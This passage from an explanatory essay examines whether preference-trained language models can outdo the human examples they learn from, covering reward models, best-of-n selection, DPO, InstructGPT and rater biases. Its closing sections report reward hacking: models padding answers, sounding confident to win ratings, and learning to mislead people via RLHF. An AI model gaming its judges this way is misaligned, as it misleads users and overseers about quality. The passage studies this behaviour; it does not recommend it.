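The square comes from the way chance variation shrinks. The share of votes from *n* choices typically strays from its true value by about 0.5 ÷ √*n*, and the margin has to be about 3.24 times as large as that. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of choices:

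| Raters who prefer the better output | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 29 |
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 51% | 26,300 |

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median pair needed 26. But six of the 34 had a margin of ten percentage points or less, and their median was about 500. These are best-case figures, because Lee leaves out ties and assumes the votes are independent.

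Lee was asking which of two models is better overall. A reward model rarely has hundreds of votes on the same two answers, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one vote per pair. The reward model can still learn by pooling votes across different pairs. Suppose that in thousands of pairs, one summary leaves out the post's main point, and raters usually choose the other. The reward model can learn that the omission is bad even though no single pair was conclusive.

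Stiennon and colleagues found signs that this pooling works. Choices that raters made with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. Removing the raters who agreed least with others did not help.

Pooling can also misrepresent raters' preferences, because the Bradley–Terry model puts every answer on one scale. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call this assumption unreasonable when the choices come from many raters. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce this cycle of majority preferences.

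### How far selection can go

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* selection. The model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with between 8 and 512 summaries at a time. Because the model writing the answers stays the same, the effect of selection is fairly easy to calculate.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive the average gain for a simple case. Assume that the quality of the model's answers follows a bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations from the average. Assume that the judge's scores follow a bell curve too, and have a correlation of ρ with true quality. Then

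expected gain = ρ × (expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve).

To see why, we can write an answer's true quality as ρ*P* + √(1 − ρ²)*Z*, where *P* is the judge's score and *Z* is everything about quality that the score misses. Choosing the answer with the highest *P* does not depend on *Z*, so the chosen answer's *Z* is zero on average and its expected quality is ρ times the highest score.

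The best of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Picking with a perfect judge would achieve all of that gain, and picking with a judge with ρ = 0.5 would achieve half, or about 0.88 standard deviations, which is the 81st percentile of the original distribution.

Such a judge doesn't have to be very good. Under the same assumptions, the chance of picking the better of two random answers is ½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π, which is two-thirds when ρ is 0.5. The lawyers who compared AI-written legal work chose the intended better answer about that often.

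| Answers to choose from | Expected maximum | Percentile with a perfect judge | Percentile with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 85th | 70th |
| 16 | 1.77 | 96th | 81st |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99th | 90th |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.9th | 95th |

More candidates can make up for a weak judge, but a judge with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 to do as well as a perfect judge does with four. When the perfect judge has a very large number of candidates, *n*, the number the weaker judge needs approaches *n* to the power 1/ρ², or *n*⁴ for ρ = 0.5. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that this rule greatly overstates the number needed at practical sizes. For four candidates, it gives 256 instead of 31.

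If the model began by matching its demonstrators, an answer at the 81st percentile is still worse than their best work. To go further, developers can train the model to produce answers like the selected ones and then select again. If the judge's errors are random each time, a second round with 16 candidates adds about 0.74 standard deviations and a third adds about 0.64. The average answer is then 2.27 standard deviations above the original average, compared with an expected 2.16 for the best of the forty demonstrations. Each round adds less than the one before because the selected answers are more alike, which leaves the judge smaller differences to detect.

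Those figures depend on the draws being independent, quality following a bell curve, and the judge being as informative about the best answers as about ordinary ones, and these assumptions may not hold. Reddy M and Karmakar found large departures from the formula in their own tests. In one, a simple automatic judge of computer programs had a correlation of about 0.5 with the programs' true quality, but achieved 0.32 of a perfect judge's result when choosing from 4,096 programs. In another, AI judges of code had a correlation of about 0.12, but achieved 0.74 of a perfect judge's result when choosing from 32 candidates.

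The AI judges did well because they were good at ranking the top candidates, which a correlation across all candidates can fail to show. A revised formula based on ranks predicted their results with a median error of about 4%. The original formula also can't explain why heavy selection sometimes makes answers worse. Selection helped more when the judges were better, and this was the only pattern that held in every test.

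Selection can keep only what the model produces, but a reward model may also give higher scores to behavior better than any it has seen. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of research on agents that learn by watching others, describes a method that starts with demonstrations ranked by quality. Researchers train a reward model to reproduce the ranking, then use reinforcement learning to train an agent to score highly. The agent occasionally outperforms the best demonstration. For example, if the better demonstrations all keep a pole balanced for longer, the reward model may learn that longer is better, and the agent can learn to balance the pole for longer than any demonstration did.

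In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), two methods outperformed the best demonstrations on a pole-balancing task, even as the researchers lowered the quality of the demonstrations. In that task, balancing the pole for longer is better. But if raters usually prefer the longer of two short answers, a reward model may also learn that longer is better, and training could then push answers well past the point where extra length helps.

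### What averaging can repair

A model can exceed an individual rater's ability to tell good work from bad if raters' errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out when developers combine many judgments. This is an exception to the common claim, which Reddy M and Karmakar state as a general limit, that a model can't exceed its judge's ability. Combining judgments doesn't cancel out errors that raters share, like the one most viewers made about the Joan Mitchell painting.

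To see how much difference this makes, let ρ be each judge's correlation with true quality, and let *s* be the share of the judges' error (measured as variance) that they all have in common. The average score of *k* judges then has a correlation with true quality of

ρ ÷ √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)(*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*)).

For judges with ρ = 0.5, this gives:

| Number of judges | Correlation if no error is shared | Correlation if half the error is shared |
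|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Best-of-16 selection gains 1.67 standard deviations with 25 judges whose errors are independent, compared with 0.88 with one judge. If the judges share half their error variance, the gain is only 1.10, and adding more judges barely raises it. A shared error also carries over from one round of training to the next. If every judge likes confident wording, the selected answers will be more confident than average, and the next round will start from a model trained on them.

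Lee shows that even slight dependence between judgments can matter when two outputs are close. If any two judgments have a correlation of *c*, then *n* of them are worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/*c*. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 1,050 independent judgments. With a correlation of 0.0001, about 1,170 judgments would be enough. With a correlation of 0.001, any number of judgments is worth fewer than 1,000 independent ones, so the target is out of reach.

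Lee found almost no such dependence among Chatbot Arena votes on the same prompt, but this check could not have detected a bias that voters have on every prompt. If everyone slightly prefers longer answers, the model that writes longer answers gets a higher share of the votes, but the votes don't look any more dependent.

Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the errors they share. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 72.6% for raters in a later project on following instructions. If the raters' mistakes were independent and every comparison were equally difficult, 72% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 83% of the time. If they shared mistakes, their accuracy could be much lower.

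Stiennon and colleagues also tested averaging directly. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If each rater's chance of agreeing had been 72% on every pair, independent of the other raters, the majority would have reached 81%. Shared mistakes or nearly tied pairs may explain the shortfall. The researchers were also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

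The pairs get harder to judge as training goes on. Raters agreed with the researchers up to 85% of the time when one summary came from an early model and the other from a person, but as little as 65% when both came from the same model after reinforcement learning. The researchers also agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on those hard pairs. When they discussed comparisons first, they agreed about 95% of the time, though some of that increase may have come from persuasion rather than better judgment.

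Training can improve a model only while raters, as a group, can tell better outputs from worse ones. A group may detect much smaller differences than any one rater can. Progress stops when the raters' combined choices are no better than chance, and the model gets worse when a bias they share outweighs the real difference in quality.

### Why train a separate reward model?

Developers can skip the reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that adjusts the language model directly until it gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. Since a reward model is trained only on the same comparisons, it cannot add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, training with or without a reward model leads to the same result.

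In practice, training through a reward model usually works better than training directly on the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues confirmed this on the Reddit summaries, using the same comparisons, starting model and training method in both cases. For the reward-model version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the language model to prefer the highest-ranked summary to the lowest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the final summaries, and the reward-model version won about 10 to 12 percentage points more often, whether the researchers used all of the comparisons or only a fraction. Adding the reward-model step even improved a model that had already trained directly on the same comparisons.

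Swamy and colleagues suggest that a good reward model is simpler than a good policy (the model that produces the answers), and that a network can learn something simple from fewer examples. In a maze, for instance, a network can judge a route once it has learned that the route must reach the exit without passing through walls, but to produce a route it must learn which way to turn at every point. Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning can use it to search for answers that score well, without any more human data.

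If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an answer is as complicated as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested that prediction in two ways. First they asked for two-word summaries, which are much simpler to produce. The reward model then improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.

Next they made judging more complicated by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in one particular human-written summary. To apply it from memory, a judge has to know the reference summary for each post, and could then write it out. This time the reward model brought no improvement. There was still room to improve, since a second pass of direct training raised the ROUGE-L score slightly.

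Both predictions came true, which is good support for the hypothesis. But each test also changed the task in other ways, so a different explanation might fit the same results.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer one. They compare two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has an extra part that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more probable the language model has become to write it:

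score = β × ln(probability after training ÷ probability before training),

where β is a fixed number. Direct preference optimization trains a model of the implicit kind, and earlier studies had found that these models often rank new answers less accurately. One proposed reason was that an implicit reward model has to learn to generate good answers as well as to recognize them.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still be very unlikely to produce a correct answer. This is possible because the score depends on the relative change in an answer's probability, which can be large while the probability itself stays tiny. To score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one, the model needs to make correct answers at most e^(δ/β) times as likely as before. When δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that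 started with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer could meet this requirement and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance.

One experiment used the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. After training, an implicit reward model ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an explicit one, but the implicit model did not produce any valid routes itself.

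Their explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on the exact words. In one experiment, they trained implicit and explicit models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. When the answers were reworded without changing their meaning, the explicit models were always right, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so learning to favor one phrasing had made the implicit models disfavor others that meant the same thing. When the models were tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on, such as code after general chat, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better.

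This weakens Swamy and colleagues' case, because it shows that a network can learn to judge answers through its own probabilities without learning to produce them. It might also explain their ROUGE-L result, since sensitivity to exact words does no harm when the measure counts exact words. However, the proof shows only that an implicit reward model can rank answers correctly, not how many comparisons it needs in order to learn this. Both explanations could be partly true.

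In either case, the gap is in the network, not in the raters. Training through a reward model could therefore be worthwhile even if the raters could write excellent answers themselves. For the same reason, the success of this training is only weak evidence that people can judge answers better than they could write themselves.

### Imitation can also beat the people it copies

A model can also surpass its demonstrators without comparisons. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online chess games, capping the players' ratings at 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. The models received no ratings and no judgments of individual moves.

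Whether a model played better than the people it learned from depended on its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favors its most probable move. At the normal setting of 1, a perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't outperform the best player, because its average performance is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

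Suppose four players in ten would make the best move in some position, and the other six would each make a different mistake. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time at a temperature near zero. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500 at low temperatures. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where the most common move was much better than the alternatives.

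The third model didn't rise above 1,500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the players it learned from made less varied moves, so there were fewer separate mistakes to cancel out. They describe a player rated 1,000 as a noisy version of one rated 1,500, but don't think the same is true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000.

Later work identifies other ways a model trained by imitation can outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of a set of invented facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave wrong answers scattered over many possibilities.

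Real people often share misconceptions, and then voting fails. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because lawyers, for example, then supply most of the text about law. A model may also combine facts known to different people. If one person knows which city a company is in and another knows who the city's mayor is, the model may be able to name the mayor of the company's city.

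These results show that a model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform its best demonstrator, contrary to the argument in *Llama 2*. They apply most clearly to tasks where many people face the same choice and the most common answer is right. Voting is less useful for a task like writing to a landlord, because two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common. Zhang and colleagues also say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

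Voting does worst when the best answer is rare. If one player in ten finds the winning move and four others make the same tempting mistake, a low-temperature imitator will make the mistake every time. Comparisons could correct this, but only if most of the players who missed the winning move would choose it when shown both moves.

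## Have models trained on judgments outdone human-written examples?

The first well-known successes of training on comparisons involved simulated robots rather than writing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize good performance but can't necessarily demonstrate it.

The best-known example in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person demonstrating the flip would have to control every joint from moment to moment. The researchers instead watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot practiced. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again.

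The only evidence for the backflip is a video, but other tasks had a score that was hidden from the robot. On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 human choices worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the method. Results on seven Atari video games were mixed, even with 5,500 choices. In the racing game Enduro, training on human choices beat a standard method that used the true score, because the raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

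None of these experiments compared the program with human demonstrations. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes teaching a backflip from a single video combined with human feedback, so people could show the movement they wanted even though they couldn't control the joints. That difficulty with execution hardly arises when someone types an answer.

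Researchers soon combined the two kinds of training. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations in 2018 and assumed that people's behavior was always preferable to the program's. They therefore aimed to match the demonstrator rather than surpass them.

### Better summaries than Reddit's

Stiennon and colleagues tested their models' summaries against human-written ones. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was trained on comparisons between summaries, and raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on comparisons, it was about 70%, or 65% after the researchers adjusted for its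 longer summaries.

The human summaries, however, were the "TL;DR" lines ("too long; didn't read") that people add to their own Reddit posts, and were not written as model answers. The raters judged how well each summary would serve someone who could not see the post, which is probably not the reader most posters had in mind. One man asked for tips about his first ever date and mentioned that he had once had a girlfriend for three years without going on a date. In his own summary, he called it a first date after three years in a relationship, which is confusing without the post, while the model's summary did not have this problem.

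A second set of summaries shows that human-written examples can be easy to outdo. Researchers often use the highlights that news sites published alongside their articles as reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave these highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, but gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged. Most of the difference was due to length, but the copied sentences still scored slightly higher after adjusting for it.

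The researchers examined 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 they added information not in the article. The raters' choices were reasonable. But if copying three sentences can beat a human-written reference, a model's doing so is weak evidence that it writes exceptionally well.

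Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of raters' time to collect comparisons. They acknowledge that they did not spend as many hours collecting careful demonstrations, which a fair test would require, because they considered it too expensive. Their experiment therefore shows that training on paid judgments works better than training on free text from the internet, but not that it works better than training on written demonstrations when both get the same budget.

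### InstructGPT and its contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used demonstrations that were better suited to their purpose. The researchers hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 comparisons each time. OpenAI used these rankings to train InstructGPT, starting from the model trained on the demonstrations.

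Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

This comparison is fairer than the one with Reddit, because people wrote the demonstrations specifically for a model to imitate. But InstructGPT beat a model trained to imitate the contractors, not the contractors themselves. A model can imitate badly, so InstructGPT could still have written worse answers than the contractors.

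InstructGPT also had more training data, because it learned from the rankings as well as the demonstrations, and its training used about 12 times as much computation. Some of its advantage may have come from training on its own outputs, since Swamy and colleagues cite studies in which interactive forms of imitation training also beat the ordinary kind.

The contractors also may not have been writing as well as they could. Thirteen thousand demonstrations is about 325 per person, too many to spend a day on each. A contractor who prefers a model's output to their own hurried answer might have written something as good with more time. That is a good practical reason to collect comparisons, but it doesn't show that the contractor can judge work they could never have written. OpenAI also generally told contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked, which kept most of the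 judging within their competence.

### What a win rate can hide

A high win rate doesn't require any answer to be better than the demonstrators' good ones. Suppose every answer is either sound or flawed, and raters always prefer a sound answer to a flawed one but choose at random between two of the same kind. If a share *f* of the imitating model's answers are flawed, and a share *g* of the feedback-trained model's, the second model wins

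½ + (*f* − *g*) ÷ 2

of the comparisons. A win rate of 73.4% then needs a difference of 47 percentage points, such as a fall from 60% flawed to 13%. The raters would only have to tell good work from bad, which is a weaker ability than judging above one's own level.

Real answers vary in more ways than this, but some of InstructGPT's improvement was clearly of this kind. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, contractors found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also more often followed instructions that are easy to check, such as a limit of two paragraphs.

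The Reddit results fit the same pattern. Raters gave a perfect 7 to 23% of the summaries posters wrote themselves, 20% of those from the model trained to imitate human summaries, and 45% of those from the model trained on feedback. The feedback-trained model reached the top of the scale about twice as often as people did, but because the scale stops at 7, the ratings can't show whether any of its summaries were better than the best human ones.

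Pretraining also complicates the comparison, because GPT-3 had learned from a huge amount of text, some of it by much better writers than the contractors, before any of them wrote a demonstration. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, although both were very rare in its later training. The review *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference training on a model's own recent outputs as mainly reshaping what the model already does, not broadly extending it. If so, the raters helped bring out skill that the model had acquired from other people.

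Someone still has to pick out the good outputs, but the judge may not need to be very capable. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used small language models as judges, trained on a limited number of human choices. Even a judge with 125 million parameters was highly effective. This supports the idea that a poor writer can be a useful judge, but it also means that good results from preference training don't prove that the judge was exceptional.

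### When the same people train and test

The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data also did the main evaluation. If they all overvalue some quality, training will give the model more of it, and they will then rate the change as an improvement.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a likely example. They told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody can accurately predict this and listed factors that might matter. The researchers suspect that contractors tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same. They found the fault by reading the outputs, and a win rate based on the same contractors' choices could have failed to show it.

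The researchers also hired new contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. The researchers then trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the original contractors and used them to predict the choices of the rest. Accuracy was 69.6%, only slightly below the 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. The model had therefore not just learned the quirks of particular people. But the new contractors came from the same agencies as the original ones, and neither test would detect a bias that most people share.

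Results were more mixed on measures that don't depend on raters' tastes. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating falsehoods. But training on human preferences made the model worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text into that training recovered much, but not all, of the loss. Contractors liked the model about equally with and without this change, so their preferences gave little sign that these abilities had declined.

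### Demonstrations and comparisons on one budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran an experiment closer to the one that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford. In more than 1,000 training runs, they gave small open models a fixed number of examples, up to 20,000, and varied the mix of demonstrations and comparisons. The tasks were summarizing, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school mathematics, the last two of which have objective tests.

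With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, the best mixtures usually contained more comparisons, often about three for every demonstration. In summarizing, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

Training on comparisons alone worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often answered in a word or a phrase without showing its work, and the training method penalizes a model for moving far from its original behavior. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first was enough to teach it the step-by-step format, and improved results by 15–20%.

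These results measure data by the number of examples, which treats a comparison and a demonstration as equally expensive. When the researchers generated mathematics data with GPT-4o, a comparison cost $0.0011 and a demonstration $0.0023. If the relative costs are similar for human work, counting examples understates the case for comparisons. However, each comparison includes two complete answers, which a person or model must write and which give the model being trained more text to learn from.

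This is the best evidence here that comparisons add something that more demonstrations would not. However, it doesn't show that human judgments improve objectively measured results. The objective result was in mathematics, where GPT-4o supplied the data. The summarizing data did come from human choices, but success was again measured by how often a judge preferred the output to a reference.

Developers have mostly kept using both kinds of data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describe demonstrations followed by comparisons as the standard sequence. More recent additions include feedback from AI judges and automatic checks of answers that are provably right or wrong. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that major companies employ teams of full-time annotators to compare outputs. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that these companies usually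 don't disclose what they pay for human data, which makes it harder to establish how they divide their spending.

Liu and colleagues give several reasons for adding comparisons. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as politeness and creativity have no single correct example to imitate. These reasons would hold even if raters could judge only answers they could have written themselves. In the survey's running example, one model's answer for the president of South Africa is Jacob Zuma and another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, and a rater who knows which is right could have written the correct answer.

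### Learning from better writers

If the demonstrations are the weak point, developers could also look for better demonstrators. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) tested this with literary prose. As in the work by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, trained writers and AI models imitated acclaimed authors. The writers chose which authors to imitate and received $75 for each passage. They could take as long as they liked, so haste is much less likely to explain any weaknesses in their writing than in that of OpenAI's contractors.

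The three AI models had already been through preference training. At first, the researchers gave them only the writers' instructions and 20 sample passages by each author. They then bought the books of 30 living authors and split the books into passages. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then trained it to produce the author's original text from that description. This is supervised fine-tuning, with an acclaimed author's writing as the demonstrations.

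Three expert judges and five general readers compared each pair of passages without knowing which was human, and the majority decided:

| | Experts preferred the human passage | General readers preferred the human passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI (150 pairs) | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 points |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's books (90 pairs) | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 points |

After the AI was trained on better demonstrations, the experts preferred its passage in 62.2% of pairs (56 of 90), a result preference training had not achieved. They also judged it closer to the original author's style in 81.1% of pairs, whereas they had favored the human imitations in 72.0% of pairs when the AI was only prompted.

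The judges' explanations suggest why ordinary preference training might fall short. General readers often praised passages for being clear or easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. A reward model trained on such choices would steer a model away from Wallace's style. A model trained on Wallace's own prose can learn to write long sentences well, even if no rater appreciates them.

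The experiment doesn't show that the model surpassed the authors it learned from. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the authors' original passages out of the quality comparison because judges might have recognized them or found them online. The fine-tuned model was also trained on far more of each author's work than the writers' instructions contained. Because GPT-4o had already been through preference training, fine-tuning on the books added to that training rather than replacing it. The result is still a problem for the claim that human writing sets a low ceiling, because the ceiling depends on whose writing developers use.

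Models trained on feedback have clearly beaten the examples they started from, or at least other models that imitated those examples. It is less clear that they did so because raters could judge between answers that were better than their own best. To test this, researchers could ask each rater to write the best answer they can, with no time limit. They could then select pairs of outputs that independent experts consider better than that answer, and check whether the rater ranks each pair as the experts do. OpenAI's contractors both wrote and ranked answers, so they were well suited to such a test, but the evaluation of InstructGPT did not include one.

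## What happens when training exploits the judges' mistakes, and can judges be helped?

In nearly all the psychological experiments, people judged work that nobody had tailored to their weaknesses. The calculus students, for example, were not writing for the social scientists who ranked their answers. The social scientists knew no calculus but ranked the answers fairly well, partly because the better ones also tended to be longer and neater. Training can make these cues unreliable, because a model learns to produce more of whatever its judges reward. If they reward length as well as quality, it can add length without adding quality.

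### A rater who likes long answers

Suppose a question takes 300 words to answer properly. Each hundred words up to 300 adds two points of value for the reader, and each hundred words of padding after that subtracts one. A rater judges this value correctly but also adds 1.5 points for every hundred words, because in the rater's experience long answers have usually been thorough.

| Words | Value to the reader | Rater's score |
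|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 7 |
| 300 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 400 | 5 | 11 |
| 600 | 3 | 12 |
| 800 | 1 | 13 |

If people's answers run from 100 to 300 words, this rater will rank every pair of them correctly, and a psychologist who tested the rater on those answers would find no errors. A model that starts at 100 words and trains on the rater's scores will improve a great deal at first. But the score keeps rising after 300 words, so training keeps making the answers longer. At 800 words, the rater gives the answers their highest score so far, although they are worse than the ones the model started with.

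A difference in bias too small to notice in how two raters rank people's answers can decide the outcome. If one rater's bonus were 0.9 points per hundred words, padding would lose more points than it gained, and the score would peak at 300 words, as it should. If the other's were 1.1 points, the score would keep rising with length.

### When the score rises and the work does not

When training exploits the judges' mistakes, researchers call it over-optimization or reward hacking. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) gives the standard account. As training goes on, the reward model's score keeps rising, while true quality peaks and then falls. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found a similar decline with direct preference optimization, so developers can't avoid the problem by skipping the separate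 reward model.

Motwani and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short stories. The training used a rubric, or list of criteria for a good story. When they marked each story against the whole rubric from the start, the marks rose almost to the maximum. But with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as an outside judge, the trained model's win rate against the original model did not rise after the first few hundred steps. The trained model repeated phrases more, and some of its stories contained stray fragments of other languages.

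The researchers also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

Motwani and colleagues therefore introduced the criteria in stages, adding a new one every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half equally. They also replaced marks with comparisons. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and under each criterion a story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The stories kept improving with this training for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs each and preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

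It is less clear how much the staging contributed. The researchers tested the two changes separately, both on stories and on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions:

| Training method | Stories: preferred to the original model's | HealthBench: improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, marks | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | not reported |
| Staged criteria, marks | 55.7% | 13.4% |
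| Staged criteria, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For stories, comparisons produced most of the benefit, although other random orders of the criteria raised the last figure as high as 81%. For medical answers, staging produced most of the benefit. The researchers suggest that a judge can mark a medical answer reliably because many of the criteria are easy to check, such as whether it lists all the side effects of a treatment. A criterion like "clear plot structure" is more subjective, so it helps to have a second story for comparison.

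A frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3-4B, made all the training judgments. As training went on, it ranked stories that were mostly better than its own, and its choices were still informative enough to improve them. This is stronger evidence that a judge can assess work better than its own than most experiments on people provide. But the judge was a language model using criteria that people had written, so its success doesn't show that people have the same ability.

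### What people's preferences leave out

Human raters have biases like the imaginary rater's bonus for length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 texts, most of them by AI models, from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought mattered. A second group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

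Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less. Anyone can see a refusal at a glance, but finding a factual error takes work. Accordingly, the crowdworkers agreed with one another more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A judge's overall impression of a response can also influence their answer to a narrow question about it. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a response to a different request. These responses were irrelevant but no less factual than any other, and the crowdworkers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked these responses as containing more factual errors.

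Hosking and colleagues then tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, without the crowdworkers' knowledge, and checked some of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

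A model trained on these crowdworkers' choices could raise its ratings just by sounding confident. There are signs that this happens. Llama 2, which Meta trained on many human preferences, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere when raters considered the two equally good. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the two models differ in many other ways. Assertiveness also correlated with overall ratings (0.68), but this may be because good answers tend to sound more confident.

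*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on feedback can raise people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers correct more often.

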